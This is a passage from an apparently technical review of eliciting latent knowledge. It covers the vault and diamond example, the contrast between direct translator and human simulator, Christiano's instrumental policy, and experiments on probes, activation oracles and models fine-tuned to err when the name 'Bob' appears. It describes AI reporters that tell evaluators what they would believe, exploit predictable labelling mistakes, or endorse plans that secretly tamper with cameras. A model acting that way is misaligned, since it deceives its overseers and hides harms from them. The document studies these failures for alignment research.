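The theorems are consistent with the orbit experiments. Vafa and colleagues' network made excellent predictions for solar systems similar to those in its training data, but nobody required it to adapt to changes such as a different law of gravity. Real training covers only a small fraction of the changes that Richens and Everitt's result requires an agent to handle.

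The theorems also do not establish where the model is stored or how easy it is to read. Both recover it from the agent's behavior, without examining any activations. They would apply equally to an agent that was just an enormous table listing the best choice for every situation, and no probe would find P stored as a number in that table. Even in a transformer, perfect prediction does not guarantee that a simple probe can read the hidden state. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that makes perfect predictions for the machine with two random digits, but whose beliefs a linear probe cannot read.

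Finally, the agent's choices reveal only facts that matter to its score. We can recover P because the score depends on the diamond's safety. If it depended only on what a picture shows, the same method would recover only the probability of the picture. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover the vault either, because the owner's cameras may fail to show the vault's state. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's goal is known and fixed, but Friedl and colleagues object that training may produce a goal other than the intended one.

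### What makes a network compute a hidden variable

The most important condition is that the variable affects something that training scores. The effect can be delayed, as it was for the machine with two random digits. But this condition is not sufficient. The force affects every orbit, but a network can predict orbits well by fitting ellipses, without computing the force. In the second half of an Othello game, the whole board determines which moves are legal, yet the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board.

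Variety helps if it makes such shortcuts fail. The Othello network trained on 20 million random games represented the board more accurately, with a probe error of 1.7%, than the one trained on championship games, with 9.4%. The two collections also differ in size, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from variety. The orbit data suggest that quantity alone is not enough, because they cover ten million solar systems but every planet in them moves along an ellipse. Training on planets pulled off course by a passing star, or on spacecraft firing their engines, would penalise a network that only fits ellipses, but neither orbit study included such cases.

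The evidence on limits is thinner. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, which presumably pushed Li and colleagues' networks towards representing the board. In a test on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that reducing the number of separate position values from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the network's map of positions. Lengthening the vector for each value beyond about eight numbers made little difference. The limits that mattered in their experiments were therefore on the network's input rather than its size. However, coarser positions eventually make forecasts less precise. A network that sees only two positions also forecasts less accurately than one that sees 100, so developers who cared only about accuracy would remove the restriction that made the force easy to read. Making a network too small could also be harmful, because a network that cannot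 represent all the hidden states has to merge or drop some of them.

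## Whether hidden facts can be read out or reported

An Othello network can represent the whole board but cannot report it, because it can only output moves. A language model can output any sentence, so experimenters can ask it for a hidden fact or try to read the fact from its activations. To score either method, they need to know the right answer. In every experiment below, they knew it and made the fact unverifiable by withholding the answer from the model or the probe. None of the results comes from a case like the vault, where nobody knows whether the camera is working.

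### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only on checkable facts can state the hidden fact behind them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on distances and directions between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance puts a place on a circle around the known city, but three suitable circles meet at one point. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

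They then asked which city each label stood for, a question absent from the fine-tuning data. The cities were Paris (City 50337), São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Across ten fine-tuned models, the answer was correct 56% of the time. The researchers also asked what people eat in each city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, and the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. This is transfer in Christiano's sense, from facts that trainers check to one they never checked.

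The models seem to have worked out the cities during fine-tuning rather than when asked. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it essentially failed. The fine-tuned models' estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, but they did worse on cities closer than any in their training data. A model could therefore name Paris and still misjudge its distance from nearby cities, perhaps because it had never had to output such short distances.

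The final step was probably small in this experiment, because GPT-3.5 had already learned from ordinary text where Paris is and what people eat there. Fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to a familiar concept. If there is an ontology mismatch, the model may have no such concept.

The same study included four other tasks:

| Task | Hidden fact | How well GPT-3.5 stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which city a label stands for | Correct 56% of the time |
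| Parity | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | 80% average probability on the correct value |
| Functions | The formula behind pairs of numbers | Correct for most simple formulas, weak on more complex ones |
| Coins | Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
| Mixture of functions | Which two unnamed formulas produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |

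In the parity task, the model sees only whether sums of several variables, each 0 or 1, are odd or even. If X1 + X2 and X1 + X2 + X3 are both odd, then X3 must be 0. If X2 + X3 is even, X2 must also be 0, so X1 must be 1. No single observation determines any of the three values, so the model has to combine observations.

The coin models had learned the hidden bias but could not state it reliably. Models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a consistently higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin. Comparing these probabilities correctly identified a model's coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. But the comparison required other models trained on coins of known bias. Without them, someone testing a single model would have had only its unreliable answer.

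Of these tasks, the mixture of functions is the most similar to the vault because its training data contain no name for the hidden variable, just as the vault's footage has no label for tampering. The other four tasks include a name, such as "City 50337", which the model may use to store what it infers. In the mixture task, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at identifying the two formulas behind them, even from a list of five. This is roughly the combination Christiano described. The models also did poorly at combining hidden facts, exceeding the baseline by only 6 percentage points when a question required composing two of the named functions.

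Treutlein and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks, and it stated the hidden facts better than GPT-3.5 on all of them. On three of those tasks, it was no better at the predictions it had been fine-tuned to make. This suggests that a model can state hidden facts better without predicting better, although OpenAI may have used different fine-tuning methods for the two models. Both models are old, and it is unclear how much newer models have improved at stating hidden facts.

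The researchers also got similar results on the parity task with Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Later work found the effect for a fact about the model itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. In some circumstances, the models then described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this result and the unnamed cities as examples of the same ability to infer a common pattern from many separate observations.

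### Two facts that the model fails to combine

A model may have a fact but be unable to use it in the next step of its reasoning. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" takes two steps, first identifying the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. A model that answers immediately never states the bridge entity, so researchers have to look for it in the model's activations.

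In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for unstated intermediate answers inside three sizes of the Llama 2 model, using 45,595 questions. They used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they measured the probability of "Stevie Wonder" just after the song's title. They then replaced the song with "Thriller", which he did not sing, and measured it again. Across the questions, the original prompt gave the intermediate answer a higher probability in about 70% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

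To test the second step, they changed the activations to raise the score for Stevie Wonder. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when they asked about Stevie Wonder's mother directly. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects that occur 70% and 60% of the time would coincide 42% of the time, so these averages are not evidence that success in the first step makes the second more likely. Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence for both steps was strong, with the two effects occurring together in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

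In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) started with 82,020 two-step questions and selected some that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own. They copied activations from the end of the first step into a different prompt that asked the model to describe them. In 41% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model, at least one of the descriptions named the bridge entity. In those cases, the model had worked out the answer to the first step, such as John Lennon, but still failed to give the final answer, Yoko Ono.

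One possible reason is that a transformer goes through its layers once, in a fixed order. If it identifies John Lennon in layer 12, only later layers can look up his spouse, and that fact may be stored in an earlier one. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared in layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and in layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and resuming the computation there. This let the model use its early layers again, and it corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers.

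These counts are generous because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pairing of a later layer with an earlier one produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Someone who did not know the answer could not tell which pair to use. The same caution applies to a more surprising result, that they could decode the correct final answer from the last position in 33% to 65% of cases where the model gave a wrong one. They tried every combination of layers three times, or more than 3,000 attempts per question for a model of this size. The order of the layers may not be the whole explanation, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models go through the steps in successive layers at all.

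Correct answers can also mislead researchers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" just because that country often appears near her name in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out this shortcut by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. For 450 of these pairs, they also trained the models to answer the two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For another 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-step question as a test.

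The models recalled the separate facts. They did well on the test if they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues then trained the first kind of fact into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second kind into later layers, so that the model could look them up in the right order. That did not help, and neither did rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in its activations.

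The models did much better with one invented fact and one ordinary one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 could sometimes say immediately who had created that person's favourite language. It was right on about 20% of such questions. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the ordinary ones about 65% of the time, so combining them perfectly should have made it right on roughly 64%. Llama 3 also had some success with two invented facts if both were in the same training document or in the prompt.

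Balesni and colleagues speculate that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to represent Hay as an answer to output, and that the model may not be able to start another look-up from this form. That would also fit the better results with Scala, which the model has presumably seen many times both as an answer and as a subject. Writing out the intermediate step avoids the problem because the model can then read the name back as ordinary text. If Balesni and colleagues are right, a reporter could have a similar problem with a predictor that represents tampering only in the form needed to forecast the next picture.

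### Answers that a model ranks first and never produces

The wrong answers described so far could be due to the model failing to finish a calculation. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same thing happens with single facts that need no intermediate step. They used about 1,700 questions on who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong.

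They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let S be a method that uses the model to give each answer a score. For a question with a set Ω of pairs, each consisting of a right answer a and a wrong answer b,

K = (number of pairs in Ω with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of pairs in Ω).

A method with K = 1 ranks every right answer above every wrong one. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of producing the answer, or of producing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question and answer.

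One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Gemma 2, a model from Google, scored the six candidate answers as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
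| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in three of these pairs when answers are scored by the probability of producing them, in five when they are scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when they are scored by the probe. The relative gap between the probe and the best external method is therefore (8 − 5)/5, or 60%.

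The average gap across all questions was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama 3, or about 40% overall. These models have seven to nine billion parameters. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5% for Qwen3, which has 32 billion parameters. Asking a model whether an answer is true was the best external method throughout, and it accounts for Llama 3's small gap. The models could often recognise answers they were unlikely to produce.

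In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model's probability of producing the answer to be below 1%. Some of these cases may be luck. With n different wrong answers, a random ranking puts the correct one first with probability 1/(n + 1), so this is not rare when the model keeps repeating the same few mistakes.

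The more serious concern is that the probe could have learned facts of its own, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on answers labelled right or wrong. To prevent this, they kept every person, book and company in the training questions out of the test questions, and they checked that the training facts did not help on the test. The probe also could not have succeeded by preferring answers the model finds likely. The right answers in training were mostly the model's first choices, so a probe that had learned this preference would have given low ranks to answers the model never produced.

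Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge that no external method can match, but they tested only three external methods and trained none of them. The comparison therefore still favours the probe, since some of the 40% may come from its training rather than from its access to the activations. A fairer comparison would include a small model trained on the output probabilities with the same labels.

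The probe was also far from reliable. The models' first choices were correct for 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding correct answers where the samples had none raised it to 32.0%. The original samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe often failed to pick it out. The facts were also of a kind that people had already written down somewhere in the training text, so a model could have learned them without inferring any hidden cause. The gap therefore shows a difficulty with the final step, but it doesn't show that the models had done the earlier work.

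### Models that err only for Bob

A reporter is most useful when the model's own output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) created such cases. They made 12 datasets and fine-tuned 96 "quirky" models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully otherwise.

The linear probes were trained on prompts where the models answered truthfully, such as those with the name "Alice". A probe that detects what is true and a probe that detects what the model is about to say get the same score there. Their scores can differ only on prompts with the name "Bob", where the models' answers can be false. On those prompts, the trained probes mostly followed the truth, especially in the middle layers, while probes on later layers were more likely to follow the model's answer.

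The most effective probe compared the activations for a statement with those for its opposite. It closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, on a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it closed 75% of the gap. It scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is itself well short of perfect. The vault's owner hopes for this kind of transfer, but a score of 0.79 means that, given one true and one false answer, the probe would rank the false one higher about a fifth of the time.

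The design made the truth easier to find than it might be in a real case. Fine-tuning trained the models to answer truthfully whenever Bob was absent, so computing the truth was directly useful in training, and the models had an established way to state it. A simple way to produce Bob's systematic errors is to compute the correct answer and then distort it, which would explain why the truth was clearest in the middle layers. A predictor trained only to forecast pictures would have had no training in truthful answers.

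Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that learns what a model's computation normally looks like and flags departures from it. It detected untruthful behaviour with a score of 0.95. An owner could use such a warning to reject a plan, but the warning would not reveal what had happened to the diamond.

### Asking another model about the activations

Researchers train each of these probes to answer one question chosen in advance. Activation oracles are more flexible. They are language models fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on conversations about activations, on classification tasks and on predicting the text before or after a stretch of activations. The last task needs no human labels, because the answer is already in the text. Even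 oracles with narrow training often did well on questions very different from those in their training, and each additional kind of training data improved them.

One demonstration used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle given the model's activations could identify both the game and the secret word, "tree".

The oracle is a capable language model, so it may add its own inferences. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one way this can happen, called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and then answers from that text. Taboo does not rule this out, even if the secret word never appears in the text, because the hints are meant to let a listener guess the word, and an oracle that recovered them could guess it too. Taking the activations from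 before the first hint or editing the stored word would be a better test.

The same paper finds faults in the training data for these oracles, both in the conversations and in the task of predicting nearby text. It proposes training on better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text that the first model wrote. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better version of the task that needs no labels.

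Simpler methods can also find a secret word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a Taboo model whose secret word appeared in neither its prompt nor its training data. Like the models that learned about City 50337, it had to infer the word from indirect evidence. The researchers recovered the word with a logit lens and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Methods that used only the model's output also worked, so ordinary questions could still reveal the word. The experiment therefore tests whether a reader can find a concept the model could already express, which is probably easier than finding one it could not.

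### What a model is poised to say

The experiments with cities, spouses and secret words all concern facts that a model could state in principle. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examine which of a model's representations it can put into words. The idea comes from a theory of the brain in which a small set of representations is available for report and reasoning, while most processing is automatic. For example, people can describe and reason with a deliberate plan, but not with the processes that adjust their posture or turn lines on a screen into words (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

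Gurnee and colleagues use a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for a similar division in language models. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how activations affect the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This indicates which concepts the activations are "poised to verbalize". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the result as a reportable part of the activations within a band of intermediate layers. The middle layers were also the best place to look for the truth in the quirky models.

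If most of a model's computation lies outside this reportable part, a hidden fact may help the model predict without coming close to being put into words. Such a fact would be in the fourth row of the earlier table but not the fifth, and would be a natural example of Christiano's missing "last mile" in a model that can already talk about almost anything else. If the model didn't mention a fact, even when asked, that would then be weak evidence that it hadn't computed it.

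A fact that this lens misses is not necessarily one the model cannot state. Consider again the diamond stored as two numbers u and v, each 0 or 1, where the diamond is there if they are equal. Suppose the model says "diamond" with strength

s = 1 − u − v + 2uv,

which is 1 if u = v and 0 otherwise. A small increase in u changes s at the rate 2v − 1, which is +1 when v is 1 and −1 when v is 0. If the two values of v are equally common, the average effect of u is zero, and so is the average effect of v. A lens that uses only average effects would find nothing about the diamond in this layer, even though the model always reports it correctly. It could find the diamond in a later layer, after the network has compared u with v.

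Finding a concept with the lens also does not show that the model will state it truthfully. The lens is designed to find what an activation would lead the model to say. In the vault example, a human simulator could be ready to say "diamond" while its representation of the theft remained outside the part it can report. Reading that representation would require a different tool, such as a probe or an oracle trained on thefts that people had already recognised.

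## Why checkable answers do not settle which final step is learned

Trainers can grade a reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and at least two different reporters get all of those cases right. The direct translator outputs what the predictor's internal state implies, while the human simulator outputs what the person judging the answer would believe. In the vault example, their answers match for every break-in the owner can recognise and differ for those that would deceive the owner.

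### Two reporters for one predictor

In Christiano and colleagues' example, both reporters start after the predictor has computed what will happen. The direct translator can use any of the predictor's values. The human simulator uses only the earlier footage, the planned actions and the predicted later footage, and predicts what a person would conclude from them.

The earlier vault calculation shows how far apart their answers can be. The predictor gave a plan a 0.9 probability of tampering with the camera and a 0.95 probability of producing a picture with a diamond. Given such a picture, the probability of tampering is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95. Suppose the owner cannot follow the plan and believes that such plans tamper with the camera only 1% of the time, but agrees with the predictor about everything else. After seeing the diamond in the picture, the owner would put the probability of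 tampering at

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02.

When asked whether the camera shows what is really in the room, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes". Both answers come from the same predictor and the same predicted picture.

In simpler cases the owner and the predictor agree, so the reporters do too:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Owner's label |
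|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot arm holds a photograph in front of the lens, in full view | No | No | No |
| The plan secretly rewrites the camera's software | No | Yes | Yes |

The owner's label for the last case is wrong. A careful owner leaves out every plan that is too complicated to follow, including this one, and both reporters then have a loss of zero.

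Cases like the last one may be rare, but a system that searches for plans that look good will tend to find them. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which ten would deceive the owner. A human simulator approves all ten, so the system may well choose one of them, even though a plan picked at random would almost never deceive anybody. Christiano and colleagues add that the simulator makes these mistakes no matter how simple the question is or how well the predictor understands the world and the language.

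One reader of a 2021 post by Christiano doubted that the two reporters are different. People set up the training, the reader argued, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so answering honestly cannot be the same as imitating them. In his example, a model reports that nobody entered a data centre, when someone had entered, taken control of the drives holding the surveillance logs and removed every trace of the visit. The reader answered that "nobody entered" might be a reasonable reply if the only visitor had permission to be there. That is a fair point about what the question means, but Christiano's intruder did not have permission, so a person who relied on the logs would give the wrong answer on either reading.

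### Replacing the question

Christiano's 2020 essay reached the same difficulty with a different argument. He began with a silent model, which predicts what Alice will say but reports nothing about her thoughts. An honest model needs the extra final step, so training that favours simple models would produce the silent one unless the loss penalised silence.

Trainers can easily penalise silence by requiring correct answers to the questions they can check and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. The silent model fails this test because it would need extra machinery even to make up a credible story about Alice's thoughts.

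Unfortunately, another model passes. Let L(x, y) be the loss that the trainers assign to answer y on input x. Christiano considers a policy that he simply calls BAD:

BAD(x) = the answer y for which L(x, y) is smallest.

When someone asks whether Alice is happy with the situation, this policy replaces the question with "What answer would sound most believable to the person asking?" Nobody can check the answer to the original question, but trainers can check the answer to the replacement, because they assign losses throughout training and can compare any predicted loss with the actual one. The silent model already has the computation needed to answer the replacement question.

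A model that always gives the answer with the lowest loss gets the lowest possible loss overall, so the honest model can at best tie with it. They tie only if the truth is always among the answers trainers rate best, and Christiano notes that the truth may sometimes look a little wrong to people. Suppose Alice is pleased about a promotion but also dreads it, for a reason nobody would guess. If trainers give the full answer a loss of 0.3 and "she is pleased" a loss of 0.1, training will push the model away from the truth.

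If trainers compare answers with human labels and assign a loss of 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, an answer's expected loss is 1 minus the probability that a person would give it as the label. The answer with the lowest expected loss is therefore the one a person would be most likely to give. The human simulator is the policy that always gives that answer. In his 2021 posts, Christiano called it the instrumental policy and called honest answering the intended policy.

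The argument assumes that the model can predict how people will judge its answers, but not that it has a goal of deceiving them or gaining influence. If a weak model predicts its trainers' judgments badly, it may get a higher loss by giving the answers it predicts they will favour than by answering honestly. Christiano expected honesty to lose this advantage by the time models reached human level. He was also sceptical of relying on a capable model to lack information about its own training, since that protection is likely to fail over time.

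He acknowledged that if trainers check many answers for consistency, a false story has to be consistent too, and people at least are not very good at lying. He also acknowledged that a model that works out the truth and then decides what to say does more computation than one that just reports the truth, which is the idea behind penalties on computation. But if both policies get the lowest possible loss, trainers cannot use the loss to control which one they get.

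### Counting the bits

Something other than the loss must then determine which of the two reporters is learned, and one candidate is simplicity. In 2021, Christiano gave illustrative numbers for the length of each model in bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice in the model's description. Under a simplicity prior, a model that takes k bits to specify has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ before any data arrive.

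| Part of the model | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| World model | N | N |
| Final step | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | N + 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

Christiano set N at one trillion, so the totals differ by less than one part in 100 million. But N cancels when we compare the probabilities:

2^−(N + 1,000) / 2^−(N + 10,000) = 2^9,000 ≈ 10^2,709.

The human simulator is therefore far more probable under the prior, even though the two models are almost identical. Training on more cases that both reporters get right does not change the ratio of their probabilities, because each case multiplies both by the same factor.

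The translator's final step is longer than the simulator's because it needs rules for putting the model's variables into words, and much of what words mean does not follow from any general principle. A good enough world model already predicts people, including the people who write the labels, so the simulator only has to find the part of that model that represents what goes into the training set.

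Christiano made up the numbers to make the example concrete, and nobody has measured them in a real network. A reader also questioned whether bits are the right unit for gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step rather than picking models from a list ordered by length. The comparison is best read as an account of how a preference for simplicity could go wrong. Christiano hoped to cancel the simulator's advantage with a two-headed training scheme, in which the same model learns both kinds of answer.

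The shortcut requires the predictor to contain a model of people, and a predictor trained only on vault footage might not have one. Christiano and colleagues think this makes little difference, because the reporter could contain its own model of how people reason. The length of the human simulator then depends on the complexity of people's picture of the world, while the length of the direct translator also depends on the complexity of the predictor's picture.

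They illustrate this with another version of the Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells. People in this world recognise a handful of objects by their behaviour. For example, one moves diagonally at speed 1 and another moves straight ahead at speed 2. The predictor tracks individual cells. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. A human simulator has to store only how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter if the objects are large enough.

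For a small predictor, the order may be reversed, because a few translation rules can be simpler than a whole model of human reasoning. Experiments on small models could therefore be too encouraging, since training might produce honest reporters there but human simulators when the same method is applied to a much larger predictor.

### How labelling errors favour the simulator

So far we have assumed that all the labels are correct. If some are wrong, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

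Suppose the direct translator is simpler and starts with an advantage of 9,000 bits, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. When the simulator correctly predicts that a yes-or-no question will be mislabelled, it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, while the translator gives it 0.01. Each such label favours the simulator by log₂(0.99 / 0.01), or about 6.6 bits, so about 1,360 of them would cancel the translator's advantage. If one label in a thousand is a predictable mistake, a dataset of roughly 1.4 million labels is enough. Christiano concluded that trainers who keep collecting data and do nothing clever about their mistakes will end up with the instrumental model, however strongly the training method's inductive bias favours honesty.

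Labelling mistakes favour the simulator only if the model can predict them. If people mislabel 10% of yes-or-no questions at random, the true answer is still the most likely label for each question, so a model that scores a point for every match does best by answering truthfully. Christiano's example is a person who counts the chairs in a room and overlooks one that is partly hidden. The wrong label favours the simulator only if the model has detected the chair and can predict that a person would miss it. The more accurately the model represents both the room and the person, the more of the person's mistakes favour the simulator.

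Even true labels can contain this kind of signal. Another reader pointed out that a question can usually be answered correctly in many ways, and that a model trained to match human text has to pick the wording a person would use. Predicting that wording probably takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. Christiano agreed that trainers would have to do something clever for honest answering to even plausibly get the lowest loss.

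### The hope that honest answers come naturally

Many researchers expect a better outcome. They hope that honest answering is natural for a model to learn, since there may be a simple way to translate its world model into language. A model that translated this way would score well on good training data, and gradient descent might find it. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he had discussed alignment with machine learning researchers for seven years, and that a large fraction of the optimists expected something like this from sufficiently capable models. Christiano and colleagues find the idea plausible at first sight, because the predictor must already model the situation to forecast it.

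Language models give some support to this hope because they already have words for the concepts people write about, as GPT-3.5 did for Paris when it identified City 50337. But they learn these words by predicting what people will write, so they also have the machinery for predicting what a person would answer. This shortens both final steps, and it is hard to say which it shortens more. Christiano and colleagues worry that as models get harder to understand, it will become less clear whether their words express what they have worked out or just predict what a person would say.

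Christiano and his co-authors are worried because it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, though they do not claim that it would find the human simulator. Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation where it fails. The builder has to find a new strategy once the breaker has a consistent example, even an unlikely one. They set this standard because they fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to develop another.

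The optimists and the vault report can therefore both be right. A strategy might work for most predictors that anyone is likely to train and still fail for some possible one. We have to measure how often honest answers carry over from easy questions to hard ones, since the game gives no estimate. Christiano drew a similar contrast with the many alignment researchers who are very sceptical of the whole project. He wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

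### Honest answers and true answers

The arguments so far are informal. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned part of them into theorems using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what influences what. They use one diagram for how the world works and another for how the model represents it, which lets them distinguish telling the truth from being honest.

An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the model's own beliefs, given what it has observed:

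P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′.

Here P is the probability in the model's diagram. An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess.

Their example is a football referee who has to rely on the linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. If another referee overrules a correct report because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes, that call is also honest but not truthful, even though this referee had all the information needed to get it right.

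This definition of honesty is weaker than the vault's owner might want. If the predictor assigns a 40% chance to someone having tampered with the camera, its best guess is that nobody has, so a reporter that answers "the camera is fine" counts as honest. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers over probabilities because they find single answers conceptually clearer and because current language models mostly make plain statements.

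Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The model's observations must be enough to determine the right answer, and the model must be sufficiently capable. They measure capability by regret, which is how much the model's score falls short of the best possible score after any change to the environment. The argument runs as follows:

1. By the earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, a model with low regret has nearly correct beliefs about how its environment works, and the errors in its probabilities shrink in proportion to the regret.
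2. If the observations determine the answer, correct beliefs would give the true answer a probability of 1.
3. Once the regret is low enough for every error to be below 1/2, the true answer has a probability above 1/2 in the model's own beliefs, so it is the model's best guess.

For such a model, a policy is honest exactly when it is truthful. This seems to help trainers, who cannot observe what a model believes but can often reward true answers. Rewarding true answers would encourage honesty in other models too, just as a referee whose calls are all checked by an infallible video review does best by giving an honest best guess, whether or not the linesmen are reliable.

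### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

Unlike the video review, the people who grade a model's answers can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues show what can go wrong when a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose a human engineer labels a set of code snippets and gets every label right. A model trained on these labels may learn to judge correctness itself or to predict the engineer's label. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they give different answers on adversarial snippets, whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to detect.

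To analyse this, they add an evaluator, E, to the diagram. The evaluator forms a best guess about Y, and the model scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. They chose this name over "human simulator" because the grading might not depend only on a person's judgment. For example, another program could do part of it.

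Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The highest-scoring answer is then the evaluator's most likely verdict, so every robustly capable model, meaning one that responds optimally throughout the training situations, is dishonest. The theorem formalizes Christiano's point about labelling errors, and it is the only one of these results that implies the simulator must appear.

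The theorem depends heavily on the word "optimally". One learnable mistake in the labels is enough to rule out a model that always answers honestly, because it would lose a point there and so be less than optimal. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a model that answered honestly despite a few rare mistakes in the labels would lose very little. Like Theorem 4.1, the theorem also assumes that the answers affect nothing relevant except the score. In the vault, where the owner acts on the answers, this assumption might hold during training but probably not afterwards.

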